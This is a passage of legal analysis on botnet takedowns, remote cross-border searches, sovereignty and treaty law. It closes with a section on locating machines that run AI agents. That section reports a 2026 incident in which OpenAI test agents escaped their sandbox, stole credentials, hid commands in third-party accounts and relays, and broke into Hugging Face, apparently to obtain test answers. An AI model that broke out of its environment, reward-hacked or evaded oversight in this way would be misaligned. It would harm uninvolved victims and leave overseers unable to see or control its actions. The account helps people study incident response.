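Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that Sekoia took a week to build a website where officials could log in, see the infections in their country and select networks to clean. When a machine at one of the selected addresses contacted the server, the server sent it the disinfection code. Thirty-four countries asked for data on their infections and 22 expressed interest in removal, but only ten went ahead. By late December 2024, the server had sent the code to 5,539 internet addresses. The Hacker News (2024) reported Sekoia's statement that those ten countries had a legal framework for the process.

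The FBI sorted machines in a similar way. Working with French police, who had access to the control server, it planned to ask each infected computer for its internet address and send the delete command only to those in the United States. The agent swore that the command would affect only American machines, which was a little too confident, because the agent conceded in the same affidavit that an internet address shows physical location only "within limits". A computer in Canada that used an American virtual private network might have appeared to be in the United States. The FBI also seems to have needed to send the address request before it could be sure where a machine was.

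Sorting machines by country respects the host state's right to decide, but it left most of the affected countries uncleaned. In a one-day count, Nigeria, India, Iran, Indonesia and the United States had the most infections, whereas the first six countries that French authorities listed as cleaned were all in the European Union. Still, ten states joined within months of the July 2024 launch, which compares well with the usual pace of mutual legal assistance. The method worked because the victims were not hiding their locations, so officials could tell from a machine's address which government to offer the choice to.

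Officials have said less about whether other countries consented to the most recent operation, which targeted Gootloader. Gootloader's operators hacked websites, used them to infect visitors and sold access to the infected computers to ransomware gangs. On 12 November 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced the removal of Gootloader from more than 100 servers and referred to newly unsealed warrants. The Dutch police's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) gave a figure of 681 websites for the Netherlands and its partners together. One server can host many websites, so both figures may be right. Neither announcement lists the countries where the websites were hosted or states whether those countries had agreed.

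The same question arose in June 2026, when officers cleaned 14,971 websites infected with SocGholish, malware that poses as a browser update. The Dutch police's *International law enforcement initiate hunt on malware group SocGholish* gave no legal basis for the cleanup. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Operation Endgame* (2026) added that the operation had disinfected 2,488 computers "worldwide". These statements suggest that police do not routinely obtain each affected country's consent, though they may have obtained it privately.

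### Is deletion a seizure?

The botnet paragraph provides for seizure but not deletion, so in the PlugX case the FBI treated the malware as the property to be seized. Rule 41 lets officers seize evidence and property used to commit a crime, and malware is arguably both. The FBI agent therefore asked for permission to "seize" PlugX by making it delete itself.

There is a reasonable case for this. Judge Rueter thought Google's copying was not a seizure because users kept possession of their files. Deletion ends possession, so by that reasoning it could count as a seizure. Officers with a suitable warrant could also have taken the whole computer, which would be a much greater intrusion than deleting one malicious program.

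But when officers seize something, they normally end up holding it. They list it in an inventory, and its owner can ask a court to return it. A self-delete command leaves nothing to hold or return. The Exchange warrant fits the rule better because agents kept a copy of each web shell, but copying was enough to secure the evidence, and the deletion was an additional step. The drafting history does not help the government much, since the committee member who discussed botnets in 2014 had in mind collecting information, not deleting software.

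Some operations have gone beyond deletion. The Emotet warrant allowed officers to seize encryption keys and server lists, but the police file replaced them with new ones. In an operation against Moobot, malware on internet routers that Russian military intelligence was using for espionage, the US Department of Justice said that officers had also changed the routers' firewall rules to keep the hackers out. The change was reversible and probably sensible, but adding a firewall rule doesn't deprive anyone of possession. The government could call it a way of carrying out the seizure, since *Dalia* gives officers some freedom in how they execute a warrant, but its main purpose was to protect the routers afterwards.

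The theory is plausible for deleting malware and weak for changing other settings. Judges have had little chance to test it, because they hear only from the government when they issue these warrants. The hackers are usually abroad and unlikely to appear in court, and a computer's owner has little reason to sue over the deletion of malware that was spying on him. Several magistrate judges have approved such operations, but for these reasons their approval gives the theory only modest support.

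### Injunctions and private lawsuits

An injunction fits the purpose of these operations better than a search warrant. Section 1345 of the federal criminal code lets the Attorney General bring a civil case to stop someone who is committing or about to commit certain kinds of fraud. The court can order whatever is needed to prevent "a continuing and substantial injury", so the government does not have to describe prevention as a seizure.

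In April 2011, a federal court in Connecticut issued such an order against Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. The order, which also relied on a similar law against illegal interception, let the government run a substitute control server and send infected machines in the United States a command to stop running the malware. Coreflood started again whenever an infected computer restarted, so the server had to keep repeating the command. The government deleted the malware only from computers whose owners had agreed in writing.

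The government can use section 1345 only if it shows fraud or one of a few other listed offences. Stealing banking passwords easily qualifies, but it would be much harder to make the case for PlugX, which hackers working for a state used to copy documents from governments and dissidents. The botnet paragraph of Rule 41 covers damage to computers generally, and the government argues that any malware damages a computer by impairing the integrity of its system. The government can also get a warrant in secret and without naming a defendant, although courts can issue emergency injunctions without advance notice as well.

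Companies can go to court themselves. Since 2010 Microsoft has brought civil suits against botnet operators, often without knowing their names. It relies on the private right to sue under the federal computer crime law, and on trademark law when criminals misuse its brands. The court can order American domain registries and hosting companies to hand over or disconnect the addresses a botnet uses. Companies and prosecutors sometimes work in parallel. In 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had used two warrants to seize five domains behind the LummaC2 malware, in coordination with Microsoft's own action (*Justice Department Seizes Domains Behind Major Information-Stealing Malware Operation*).

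These orders mainly affect the infrastructure around a botnet and usually leave the malware on the victims' machines. A foreign registry may ignore an American court, and a private company can make mistakes that affect many people. In 2014 Microsoft obtained control of domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service criminals were abusing, and cut off many of No-IP's legitimate customers. Microsoft blamed a technical error and later settled with No-IP.

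### Damage, consent and notice

The FBI's main reply to the ACLU's warning about damage to computers is that it tests its commands first. Before the Exchange operation, it ran the delete command on one of its own servers, found no effect on other files or services, and briefed an outside expert on the code. It also tested the PlugX command. Sekoia had developed a second method that would also have cleaned infected USB drives, but Aimé and Meslay called it "very intrusive" because it rearranged folders and deleted files. Using the simpler command reduced the risk of damage. But a test on a few machines cannot cover every old or unusual computer that a botnet has infected, and owners who never hear of the operation are unlikely to connect a later fault with it.

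Elaine Lammert, a former FBI lawyer, argued in an interview with The Cipher Brief that the rule contains the safeguards, including the inventory that officers must give the judge afterwards. She also said that the amendment did not authorise any technique that was previously unlawful. That claim assumes that the law already allowed officers to delete software from a victim's computer.

None of the four American operations depended on the owners' consent. The government's justification is that many owners would never act. After Microsoft published the Exchange flaws in March 2021, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency ran a public campaign, but web shells were still present at the end of the month. The agent who applied for the warrant thought most remaining victims would not remove them, because the files had unique names and were hard to find, or because the owners lacked the skill. Asking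 owners first could also warn the hackers, who might change the malware before agents could delete it. Infected machines also harm people other than their owners. The Justice Department linked Gootloader to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, with losses of about $28.8 million.

These reasons justify acting before the owner agrees, but they do not excuse poor notice afterwards. Owners need to know about an infection even after it is gone, since the hackers may have taken their files or passwords. In the Exchange case, the FBI planned to email the contacts listed in public domain registration records, after a delay of up to 30 days. For PlugX it had only IP addresses, so it asked the victims' internet providers to pass the warrant on, and planned notices on government websites. The notices went out more than four months after the FBI began deleting PlugX. Home IP addresses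 often change, so by then some providers may not have known which customer to tell.

### Control channels and delete commands

All four operations relied on access that the hackers had built for themselves. The Exchange web shells accepted commands from anyone with the password. The other three programs contacted control servers and carried out the commands they received. PlugX was especially easy to take over because its programmers had not used public-key cryptography, which would have let the malware verify who sent its commands.

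The work is much harder without a central server. Infected machines in Sality, a botnet dating from 2003, passed commands directly to one another. According to TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet*, Europol said that taking out parts of such a network does not necessarily bring down the rest. The security company CrowdStrike cut the infected machines off in late August 2026 by infiltrating the connections between them. The US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* does not mention any uninstall command. Internet providers and national response teams have to help owners remove the malware.

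Controlling or shutting down a central server does not always remove malware permanently. In November 2026, Google shut down the servers behind XCPE, which had infected more than 1.3 million devices, mostly television boxes. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) explains that the malware reinstalls itself from a protected part of the device's storage after a restart, so deleting the app does not remove it. PlugX could also return, because the delete command did not clean infected USB drives, which could reinfect the same computers.

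## International law when the affected state is not known

A warrant makes a remote search lawful in the country that conducts it. The state where the machine is located did not issue the warrant and can still object that foreign police acted on its territory. Russia made this objection to a search the FBI conducted in 2000, though in that case the agents knew where the servers were.

### The FBI's download from Russian servers

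In November 2000 the FBI invited two Russians it suspected of hacking American companies, Vasily Gorshkov and Alexey Ivanov, to a job interview in Seattle with a fake company called Invita. To demonstrate their skills, the men logged in to their own computers in Russia, and software on the Seattle machines recorded their passwords. After the arrests, agents used the passwords to copy files from the Russian computers without a warrant. They got one before reading the copies.

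Gorshkov asked a federal court to exclude the files, and Judge John Coughenour refused in May 2001. He held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property in Russia, that copying was not a seizure, and that Russian law did not govern what the agents did. Russia's security service disagreed on the last point and in 2002 opened a criminal case against one of the agents for unauthorised access.

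Lawyers have often cited the case as an example of access with consent under Article 32b of the Budapest Convention, although the convention did not exist at the time. The Council of Europe's Transborder Group rejected that reading in its 2012 report because the men had not agreed to give access.

The case would have been harder if the two men had hidden their servers behind Tor and the agents had not known which country they were entering. Russia would have had the same complaint, but the agents would not have known which government to ask.

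### Is a remote search abroad a breach?

The experts who prepared the Council of Europe's 1995 recommendation on computer searches agreed that investigating inside a computer in another state may violate that state's sovereignty, and that police therefore need its consent first. According to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, for example, police violate a state's sovereignty if they take over a botnet's control servers there to collect evidence without the state's consent, even if they damage nothing.

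One reply to the orthodox view is that no officer leaves the country and nobody carries anything away. The Transborder Group noted that a state can exercise its authority without doing anything physical, and cited the International Court of Justice's 2002 *Arrest Warrant* judgment. The court held that Belgium had infringed the immunity of Congo's foreign minister by issuing and circulating a warrant for him, although nobody had arrested him. That case was about immunity, not territory, so it supports the orthodox view only by analogy.

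Governments disagree about the wider rule. In 2018 Britain's Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said he was not persuaded that sovereignty creates a specific rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. In 2019 the French defence ministry took nearly the opposite view, that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by a state may breach French sovereignty. Neither was discussing police searches, and a government can share Wright's doubts while accepting the narrower *Lotus* limit on enforcement. On balance, there is more support for the orthodox view that searching a server in a known foreign state without that state's agreement breaches international law.

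### Does not knowing excuse it?

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on when states are responsible for breaking international law. Under the articles, a state is responsible when its officials' conduct breaches one of its international obligations. The articles do not generally require intent or carelessness, though a particular obligation may. The *Lotus* limit contains no exception for officers who did not know where the server was. If a hidden server turns out to be in Denmark, Denmark can therefore complain, whatever the officers believed about its location.

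The nearest thing to a plea of ignorance is force majeure. It covers an irresistible force or an unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible for a state to comply, for example when a storm drives a military aircraft into foreign airspace. An earlier draft also covered events that made it impossible for the state to know that it was breaching an obligation, but the Commission dropped those words. Even that draft would not have helped much in a Tor investigation. Agents who search computers through Tor can foresee that many will be abroad, and they can comply by not searching. (A state might also plead necessity or countermeasures, but those are separate grounds with strict conditions, and neither rests on ignorance.)

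If foreign police may not enter a hidden server and the host state does not know that it is there, a strict rule could protect the server from every police force in the world. That serious problem is an argument for changing the rule, but it does not prove that states have already agreed to an exception.

### What the Budapest Convention permits

Two articles of the Convention come close to covering the problem. Article 19(2) requires member states to let police who are lawfully searching one computer quickly extend the search to another if the data they want is there. The second computer must be lawfully accessible from the first, and both must be in the state's own territory. When Norwegian police searched the local branch of a company, they found that it kept all its business files in another country. The Transborder Group acknowledged that Article 19(2) leaves open which rules apply when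 officers cross a border without noticing, or cannot tell where the second computer is.

Article 32 is the only article that allows access across borders without asking the other state. Under Article 32a, police may read public data wherever it is, so an unknown location does not matter for an ordinary website. Article 32b allows access with consent, but only to data "located in another Party". The committee's agreed guidance, the Council of Europe's *Transborder access to data (Article 32)* (2014), confirms that Article 32b does not apply when the location is uncertain. Spoenle had already warned that using it in such cases might count as a procedural error.

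Consent would often be missing anyway. Suspects have little reason to consent, and under the guidance a provider normally cannot consent for its customers, because it holds their data but does not own it.

When the location of data is unknown, the guidance leaves each state to judge whether a search is legitimate under its own law and international law, and in view of its relations with other states. Under Article 39, the Convention neither authorises nor precludes searches that Article 32 does not cover. The United States relied on this in 2012, when it told the Transborder Group that its officers might occasionally search across borders in other ways, particularly when they did not know where the data was. But the *Lotus* rule forbids enforcement abroad unless another rule permits it, and the Convention does not permit these searches merely by not precluding them.

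The Portuguese prosecutor Verdelho (2019) reports in *Obtaining digital evidence in the global world* that Russia refused to join the Convention because of Article 32, even though the article grants only a narrow permission.

### Looking for another connecting factor

If the location of data cannot determine which state may act, some other criterion must. Spoenle tested several, which are easiest to compare in a single case. Suppose the detective with the mail password works in Lisbon and has arrested her suspect, a Brazilian, there. His mail is in a cloud service that moves it between countries.

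Under the flag principle in the law of the sea, a ship is subject to the law of the state whose flag it flies, wherever it sails. Data also moves around, so a similar rule could use information attached to it, such as the place where a phone took a photograph, as its "flag". But the detective can see this information only after opening the mailbox, which is the step she needs permission for, and she might then find photographs from Spain and documents from Brazil. Spoenle also looked at space law, including the agreement on the International Space Station, but found that it too relies on registration and nationality.

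Under a nationality test, the relevant state would be Brazil, which is not investigating. The test would help the detective only if her suspect were Portuguese, and many online criminals are not nationals of the states that pursue them. Data also has no nationality, so she would first have to connect the mailbox to the suspect.

Relying on the suspect's presence is more sensible, because he is in Lisbon, where Portuguese courts can protect his rights, and Portugal has an obvious interest in the case. But the police cannot tell from his presence which data they may open. If he also knew the password to his employer's accounts in Brazil, his arrest in Lisbon would be a poor reason for reading them.

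Spoenle's solution was to connect data to a person through the power of disposal, without using location. A person has this power if he may access, change and delete the data and keep others out. Police can check who has it beforehand, because the user name and password normally show whose account it is. Spoenle proposed six conditions, and police would have to meet all of them. The table applies these conditions to the mailbox and to a fraudster's server behind Tor.

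| Condition | The mailbox in Lisbon | The server behind Tor |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud technology makes the location unknown or uncertain | Met | Not met, because Tor hides the location |
| Police get in with the proper credentials and nothing else | Met | Not met if they exploit a software flaw |
| The credentials belong to a suspect, or a suspect uses them | Met | Not met without credentials |
| Police obtained the credentials lawfully | Met | Not met without credentials |
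| Police do not seek the provider's help | Met | Met |
| The suspect is in the investigating state or is its national | Met, because he is in Lisbon | Unknown |

The proposal therefore works for an arrested suspect's cloud account, but not for the hidden machines that Rule 41 was amended to reach. Spoenle limited it deliberately because he expected states to be very reluctant to accept foreign coercion on their territory, and he regarded logging in with a valid password as less than coercion.

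He also saw risks to privacy. Police might read someone's private notebook while investigating a political remark, so he suggested limiting the power to serious crimes or urgent cases. Other possible safeguards were a judge's order, notice to the account holder and the provider, and a date for deleting the copies.

Relying on the power of disposal requires a treaty, and a treaty cannot give up the rights of states that have not joined it. When a server's location is unknown, a detective in Lisbon cannot tell whether it is in a state that has joined. Parties could promise not to complain about each other's searches, which would help, but a search might still turn out to have taken place in a state outside the treaty, such as Russia.

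### Why governments did not agree on a rule

The Transborder Group set out five options in its 2012 report. The first relied on the power of disposal. The second would have allowed access with consent even when the data's location was unknown. The third would have let police use lawfully obtained passwords, and the fourth would have removed the words "in its territory" from Article 19(2). The fifth would have allowed access without consent in emergencies or in good faith, and it came closest to excusing officers who did not know where the data was. Good faith would have covered officers who were not sure that a system was abroad, or who had obtained foreign evidence by mistake.

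In June 2013 the committee that oversees the Convention decided to start work on a new protocol in 2014. The same month, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents on mass surveillance. By December the committee had put the protocol on hold, partly because it feared that the reports would harm the negotiations.

The EU's data protection authorities also objected. They wrote that the law of the searched state must govern the search, so that police could not avoid European safeguards by searching from abroad. This demand is reasonable when the state is known, but an officer who cannot identify the state cannot apply its law. A committee of the European Parliament warned of "unfettered remote access" and opposed any protocol that widened Article 32. Members of the Transborder Group met with committee members in September 2014 but did not change their minds.

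The Council of Europe's *Transborder access to data and jurisdiction* (2014) concluded that a protocol was needed but not feasible. It found that some ministries opposed foreign access to data in their own country while ignoring or tolerating their own police's searches abroad. It predicted that without an agreement, more countries would act alone, with unclear safeguards.

The committee then set up the Cloud Evidence Group. The group's final report (Council of Europe, September 2016) lists further possible connecting factors, including the provider's headquarters, the location of its subsidiary and the state where the suspect signed up for the service. It again proposed a protocol, with a clearer framework and stronger safeguards for the cross-border access police already practised. Kleijssen and Perri (2017), in *Cybercrime, Evidence and Territoriality*, record that in June 2017 the committee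 approved terms of reference for a protocol to help police secure evidence in foreign, multiple or unknown jurisdictions.

In late 2019, the drafters were still working on direct access, which they called "extension of searches", according to a Council of Europe meeting record. The Second Additional Protocol covers orders to providers but leaves out direct access. Eurojust's *Trans-Border Access to Stored Computer Data under Article 32* (2024), a guide from the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, gives the official explanation that the subject needed more work, time and consultation than the schedule allowed.

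The guide also mentions a concern that an agreed rule might restrict searches that many member states already allowed, while other states' laws prohibited such searches on their territory. Strict conditions would therefore have taken away powers the first group was using, and loose ones might have kept the second group from joining, a conflict that more drafting time would not have resolved.

The committee continued its work on the subject through a group set up to report on options during 2022 (Council of Europe, *Working group on undercover investigations and extension of searches*, 2021). Much of the later work has been about how states use their existing powers. Wahl (2024), in *CoE Report on Search and Seizure of Stored Computer Data*, describes an assessment of Article 19 in 74 countries, and the Council of Europe asked member states to report by 30 June 2026 on what they had done in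 response.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is no more permissive. Article 28 also limits extended searches to a state's own territory, and the treaty has no equivalent of the Budapest Convention's Article 32. Under Article 5, the treaty does not entitle a state to perform functions in another state's territory that are reserved for the other state's authorities. According to an EU document published by EU Monitor, the treaty creates a basis for cooperation with many countries that have no agreement with the EU or its members. An officer can therefore ask more states for help, but she still has to know which one to ask.

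### States that legislated alone

Many states already let police read data of unknown location without a treaty. In a survey of 18 countries in 2009 and 2010, the Convention committee asked what police could do if they searched a suspect's premises and found a computer switched on, with access to data stored elsewhere. Police in 13 countries could read the data if its location was not apparent. If it was clearly abroad, only seven countries allowed this, and ten required the suspect's cooperation. (The Transborder Group's report lists Japan under both answers, so the figures are approximate.) Under some of these laws, an officer who found out where the data was could lose the right to read it, which gives officers a reason not to check.

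The states were much more cautious about hacking. Even when a computer's location was unclear, most let police use special software to enter it only in very limited circumstances or not at all. Almost none allowed it if the computer was clearly abroad.

Portugal's Cybercrime Law of 2009 has one of the widest rules. Under Article 15(5), police searching one computer may extend the search to any other that the first can legitimately access. According to Verdelho, the second computer may be in Portugal, abroad or in an unknown place. With the right authorisation, the Lisbon detective could therefore open her suspect's webmail from his laptop. Portuguese law also treats programs as data and irreversible deletion as a form of seizure. Together, these rules might let officers delete a program on a foreign server.

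Portuguese law gives foreign police less access to data in Portugal than it gives Portuguese police to data abroad. Under Article 25, foreign police may access data in Portugal without Portugal's permission only if the data is public or a person with authority over it consents. A Spanish officer would need permission to do in Portugal what Article 15(5) lets a Portuguese officer do in Spain. Verdelho admits that international law does not recognize national rules of this kind, and that many countries treat investigations by foreign authorities on their territory as a crime.

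A Belgian law passed in 2000, a year before the Budapest Convention, lets an investigating judge extend a computer search to another system if this is necessary to find the truth and either other measures would be disproportionate or evidence might disappear. The search may cover only the parts of that system that the first computer's users can access, so police cannot move from a suspect's bank account to every account at the bank. If the data turns out to be abroad, officers may only copy it.

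Hungary lets police access data stored anywhere if they can reach it through a system in Hungary without bypassing the system's security. Serbian authorities told the Transborder Group that they consider such data to be in Serbia once it reaches the screen there. That resembles the American government's argument in the Texas case and has the same weakness, because the foreign server still has to find and send the data.

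Dutch law first prohibited police from searching systems abroad and later allowed it under certain conditions. The official explanation of the older law said that police could not continue a search on systems abroad and had to use mutual legal assistance. Even so, in the Descartes case, a Dutch judge let police search Tor servers that held violent child abuse images and that police knew were outside the country, probably in the United States. The officers copied the images, destroyed the originals, blocked access to them and left a notice for anyone who tried to view the material. They shared the copies with American authorities.

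Since March 2019, Dutch law has let police hack into computers with an investigating judge's authorisation and, for the more serious crimes, make data inaccessible. According to the government's explanation of the law, police may go ahead if they cannot reasonably discover where the computer is. If they learn that it is in another country, they must ask that country for assistance. Under this rule, unlike those in the 2010 survey, officers are expected to try to find the location first. It is the better model, but no other state has to accept it.

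### Telling the other state afterwards

A state that could not ask in advance can at least tell the host state later. In Belgium, the investigating judge must tell the justice ministry as soon as data turns out to be abroad, and the ministry informs the other state if it can reasonably identify it. A Belgian prosecutor and an investigating judge told the Transborder Group in 2012 that this was rarely possible.

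Spoenle thought a duty to notify states was inappropriate for the same reason, since police often do not know where cloud data was stored even after reading it. That is true of email scattered across servers, but a successful search of a hidden computer usually reveals its internet address, and therefore which country to notify.

The Budapest Convention allows notice under Article 32b but does not require it. EU law requires notice for some interceptions. Article 31 of the European Investigation Order Directive of 2014 applies when one member state intercepts the communications of somebody in another member state without needing that state's technical help. The intercepting state must notify the other state beforehand if it knows the person is there, or immediately if it finds out during or after the interception. The other state then has up to 96 hours to object if its own law would not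 have allowed the interception in a similar domestic case. It can have the interception stopped and forbid or restrict the use of what the police have already collected.

In April 2024 the EU Court of Justice applied Article 31 to hacking, in a case about EncroChat, a company that sold encrypted phones popular with criminals. EncroChat's server was in France. In 2020 French investigators, working with Dutch colleagues, used the server to send the phones software that collected their messages. The software reached 32,477 users in 122 countries, including about 4,600 in Germany. A Berlin court trying one of the German users asked the EU Court whether France should have notified Germany.

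The Court held that putting such software on phones to collect traffic, location and message data is interception under Article 31, so the intercepting state must notify the state where the user is. If the intercepting state cannot identify the right authority there, it may notify any authority it considers appropriate. The Court added that this duty protects users as well as the notified state's sovereignty. It also required criminal courts to disregard evidence that is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings if the defendant cannot effectively comment on it.

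The judgment gives EU states a workable answer to the timing problem. Police may begin without knowing the country, but once they know it, its government has a real decision to make. The duty covers only member states that take part in the directive, which Denmark and Ireland do not, so most of the 122 countries could not rely on it. It also depends on where the person is, not where the server is.

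Late notice to the affected state works better when foreign police have copied data than when they have deleted it. Germany could have kept EncroChat messages out of its courts after hearing from France. If police have erased a program or shut down a server, an objection within 96 hours may come too late to undo the damage.

### Ghappour against Kerr and Murphy

The most direct debate on this question is between American scholars. In *Searching Places Unknown* (2017), the law professor Ahmed Ghappour argued that FBI hacking on Tor would inevitably reach computers abroad. He thought the result might be the largest extraterritorial expansion of enforcement jurisdiction in American law enforcement history. He also objected that ordinary investigators and prosecutors choose the target and the method, even though the search may cause a dispute with a foreign government. He wanted officials responsible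 for foreign policy to make more of these decisions.

Orin Kerr, who had helped draft the Rule 41 amendment, and the international lawyer Sean Murphy replied in *Government Hacking to Light the Dark Web* (2017) that Ghappour had overstated both the diplomatic danger and the legal problem. Governments had generally cooperated in such investigations instead of protesting. Kerr and Murphy doubted that international law clearly forbids a search when the agents cannot know which country the computer is in.

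Ghappour is right about the scale, since FBI agents could hardly have travelled to as many countries as the Playpen warrant reached. The Russian case against the FBI agent also shows that there is a diplomatic risk. But Russia was responding to agents who had knowingly entered Russian computers, and Kerr and Murphy are more convincing about how governments usually react when a search identifies child abusers whom those governments can then arrest.

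Their legal argument is weaker. Customary law changes when states act in a certain way and accept that the law allows it. A government's silence is poor evidence of acceptance if it never learned of the search, or if it kept quiet because the results were useful. The practice that states have written into their own laws supports using a suspect's password when the location is unclear much more than it supports hacking. Many of the best-known operations also involved child abuse, which nearly every government wants to stop. A government would be much less likely to stay silent if foreign police had searched its officials' computers or disabled a server used by one of its companies.

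## Finding the machines on which an AI system is running

Police looking for a hidden website are usually looking for one server. An AI system that carries out tasks on its own normally uses several machines at once, and they may belong to different companies in different countries. A government that wants to halt the system has to decide which of those machines to target before it can work out whose permission it needs.

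### The parts of a running AI system

Whenever the model is producing text, its weights have to be in fast memory, next to the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. A much simpler program, called a harness, directs the model. It sends the model a task, carries out any command in the reply, such as running code, and returns the result so the model can produce the next step. Developers call a model working in this loop an agent. An agent may also use accounts, storage and relays elsewhere on the internet.

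An AI model's memory needs largely determine where it can run. Some of the largest models that anyone can download have about a trillion weights, which take up about a terabyte at one byte each. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes, enough for such a model, but it draws more than ten kilowatts and needs powerful cooling, so its owner nearly always keeps it in a data centre.

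Users can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, which lowers its quality somewhat. In a comment under Hugging Face's blog post *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a reader wrote that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers could run GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model. A blog comment is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because four Sparks have 512 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with 27 billion weights shrinks to about 14 gigabytes and fits on a single gaming graphics card, though it is much less capable than the strongest models.

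In practice, the strongest models run in data centres, while weaker ones can run on a home computer. The harness can run on a laptop or a cheap rented server, even on a different continent from the model, because the two exchange little more than text.

An agent that loses a relay or a storage account can often find another, but its harness can do nothing without a model to query. A government therefore usually most needs to find the machines holding the weights, unless the harness can switch to another copy of the weights or to a different company's model.

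### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For about a week, nobody at Hugging Face knew whose agents they were.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, but an unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion. The agents got out of their test environment through flaws in an internal OpenAI software service. They then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the solutions to their test.

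The timeline below combines the two companies' accounts.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July | Agents run code on an outside company's server and begin storing files in a stranger's account |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses its own credentials to an agent |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
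| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, having closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security alert inside OpenAI leads staff to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies match their evidence |
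| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI dates the compromise to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), starts on 9 July because it includes two days of activity on an outside server before the agents got into Hugging Face. Hugging Face staff reconstructed the timeline's roughly 17,600 actions from logs on that server.

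The forum user skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's estimate that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. This fits the roughly 58 hours between the first disclosure of credentials in OpenAI's timeline and the last action in Hugging Face's. However, Hugging Face's record begins at 02:28 on 9 July, six hours before agents first ran code on the outside server in OpenAI's timeline, at 08:30. Hugging Face's earliest entries may be failed attempts.

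The accounts also differ by a day on when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the contact under 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. The written report is probably more reliable, because it specifies that OpenAI made contact the day after Hugging Face's disclosure.

### Other people's accounts and servers

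The agents did much of this through the accounts and machines of people who had nothing to do with the test. They found a password or key in a public archive of leaked text. It was for someone's account at a storage company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", and the agents kept stolen credentials and attack files in that account from 9 to 13 July.

The agents' main relay was a server at Modal, a cloud company. One of Modal's customers had left a hacking-test application open to the internet, and an agent took full control of the application's container (a walled-off section of a server). From there, agents sent requests to Hugging Face and passed the results on through public text-sharing sites. They did not break into Modal's own platform.

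The agents controlled the Hugging Face servers they had compromised through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. Every five seconds, a script on each server downloaded a file of commands from the dataset, ran any new ones and uploaded the output, so the agents did not have to connect to the servers directly. In another case, they had a public screenshot service open a page that fetched data from Hugging Face, and then read the data from the picture. That request would have reached Hugging Face from the screenshot service's address.

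### What each company could see

Hugging Face's staff knew a lot about what the attackers had done but little about where they were. They had more than 17,000 recorded events and knew which credentials the attackers had touched. In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face described many short-lived sandboxes and a control system that moved between public services. The company did not know which model was involved, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions.

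Police would have had to look in different places depending on whether the model was commercial or open-weight. A commercial model runs on known hardware at a company that keeps customer accounts, while an open-weight model could have been on anybody's machine in any country. In fact, the model was neither, and its developer was running it.

Only OpenAI could see which test each agent was working on and read the internal message board where agents shared stolen credentials. But its staff had not connected any of this with Hugging Face. On 27 June they had traced suspicious network activity to the same type of test, and on-call staff had advised that there was no need to stop it. The alert on 19 July also concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems.

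OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the connection almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion, and its investigators had also found the Organization 1 account and the host name of OpenAI's internal software service. This evidence pointed to OpenAI, but the two companies had to compare what they knew before they could be confident.

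For that week, this was a case of lost location, because Hugging Face could not have told the police which country the model was in. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies without knowing who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

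The models stayed on OpenAI's hardware throughout, so their weights did not escape, and OpenAI could stop the agents without a warrant or another state's consent. It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, but then identified another, little-used version and shut it down on 29 July. If a company can overlook a running model on its own hardware for six days, outside investigators are likely to find it much harder to locate every model.

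### Network logs and provider records

If OpenAI had never contacted Hugging Face, police would have started with Hugging Face's logs, which led to the server at Modal. Modal is an American company, so a US court could have ordered it to disclose the customer's name and the connection records. The customer would have turned out to be another victim, but the records might have shown who else was connecting to the container. A second order, to Organization 1, could have produced the addresses from which someone had logged in to the storage account.

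One of these trails would probably have led to OpenAI's network eventually. But investigators would have needed a separate order for each company in the chain, and the trail would have ended at any company that had already deleted its logs. A relay in a country that required a formal treaty request could have added months.

AI can speed up part of this work. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse its event log and establish what had happened, and reported that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials outside the company. However, the agents could not provide records that only Modal or OpenAI had.

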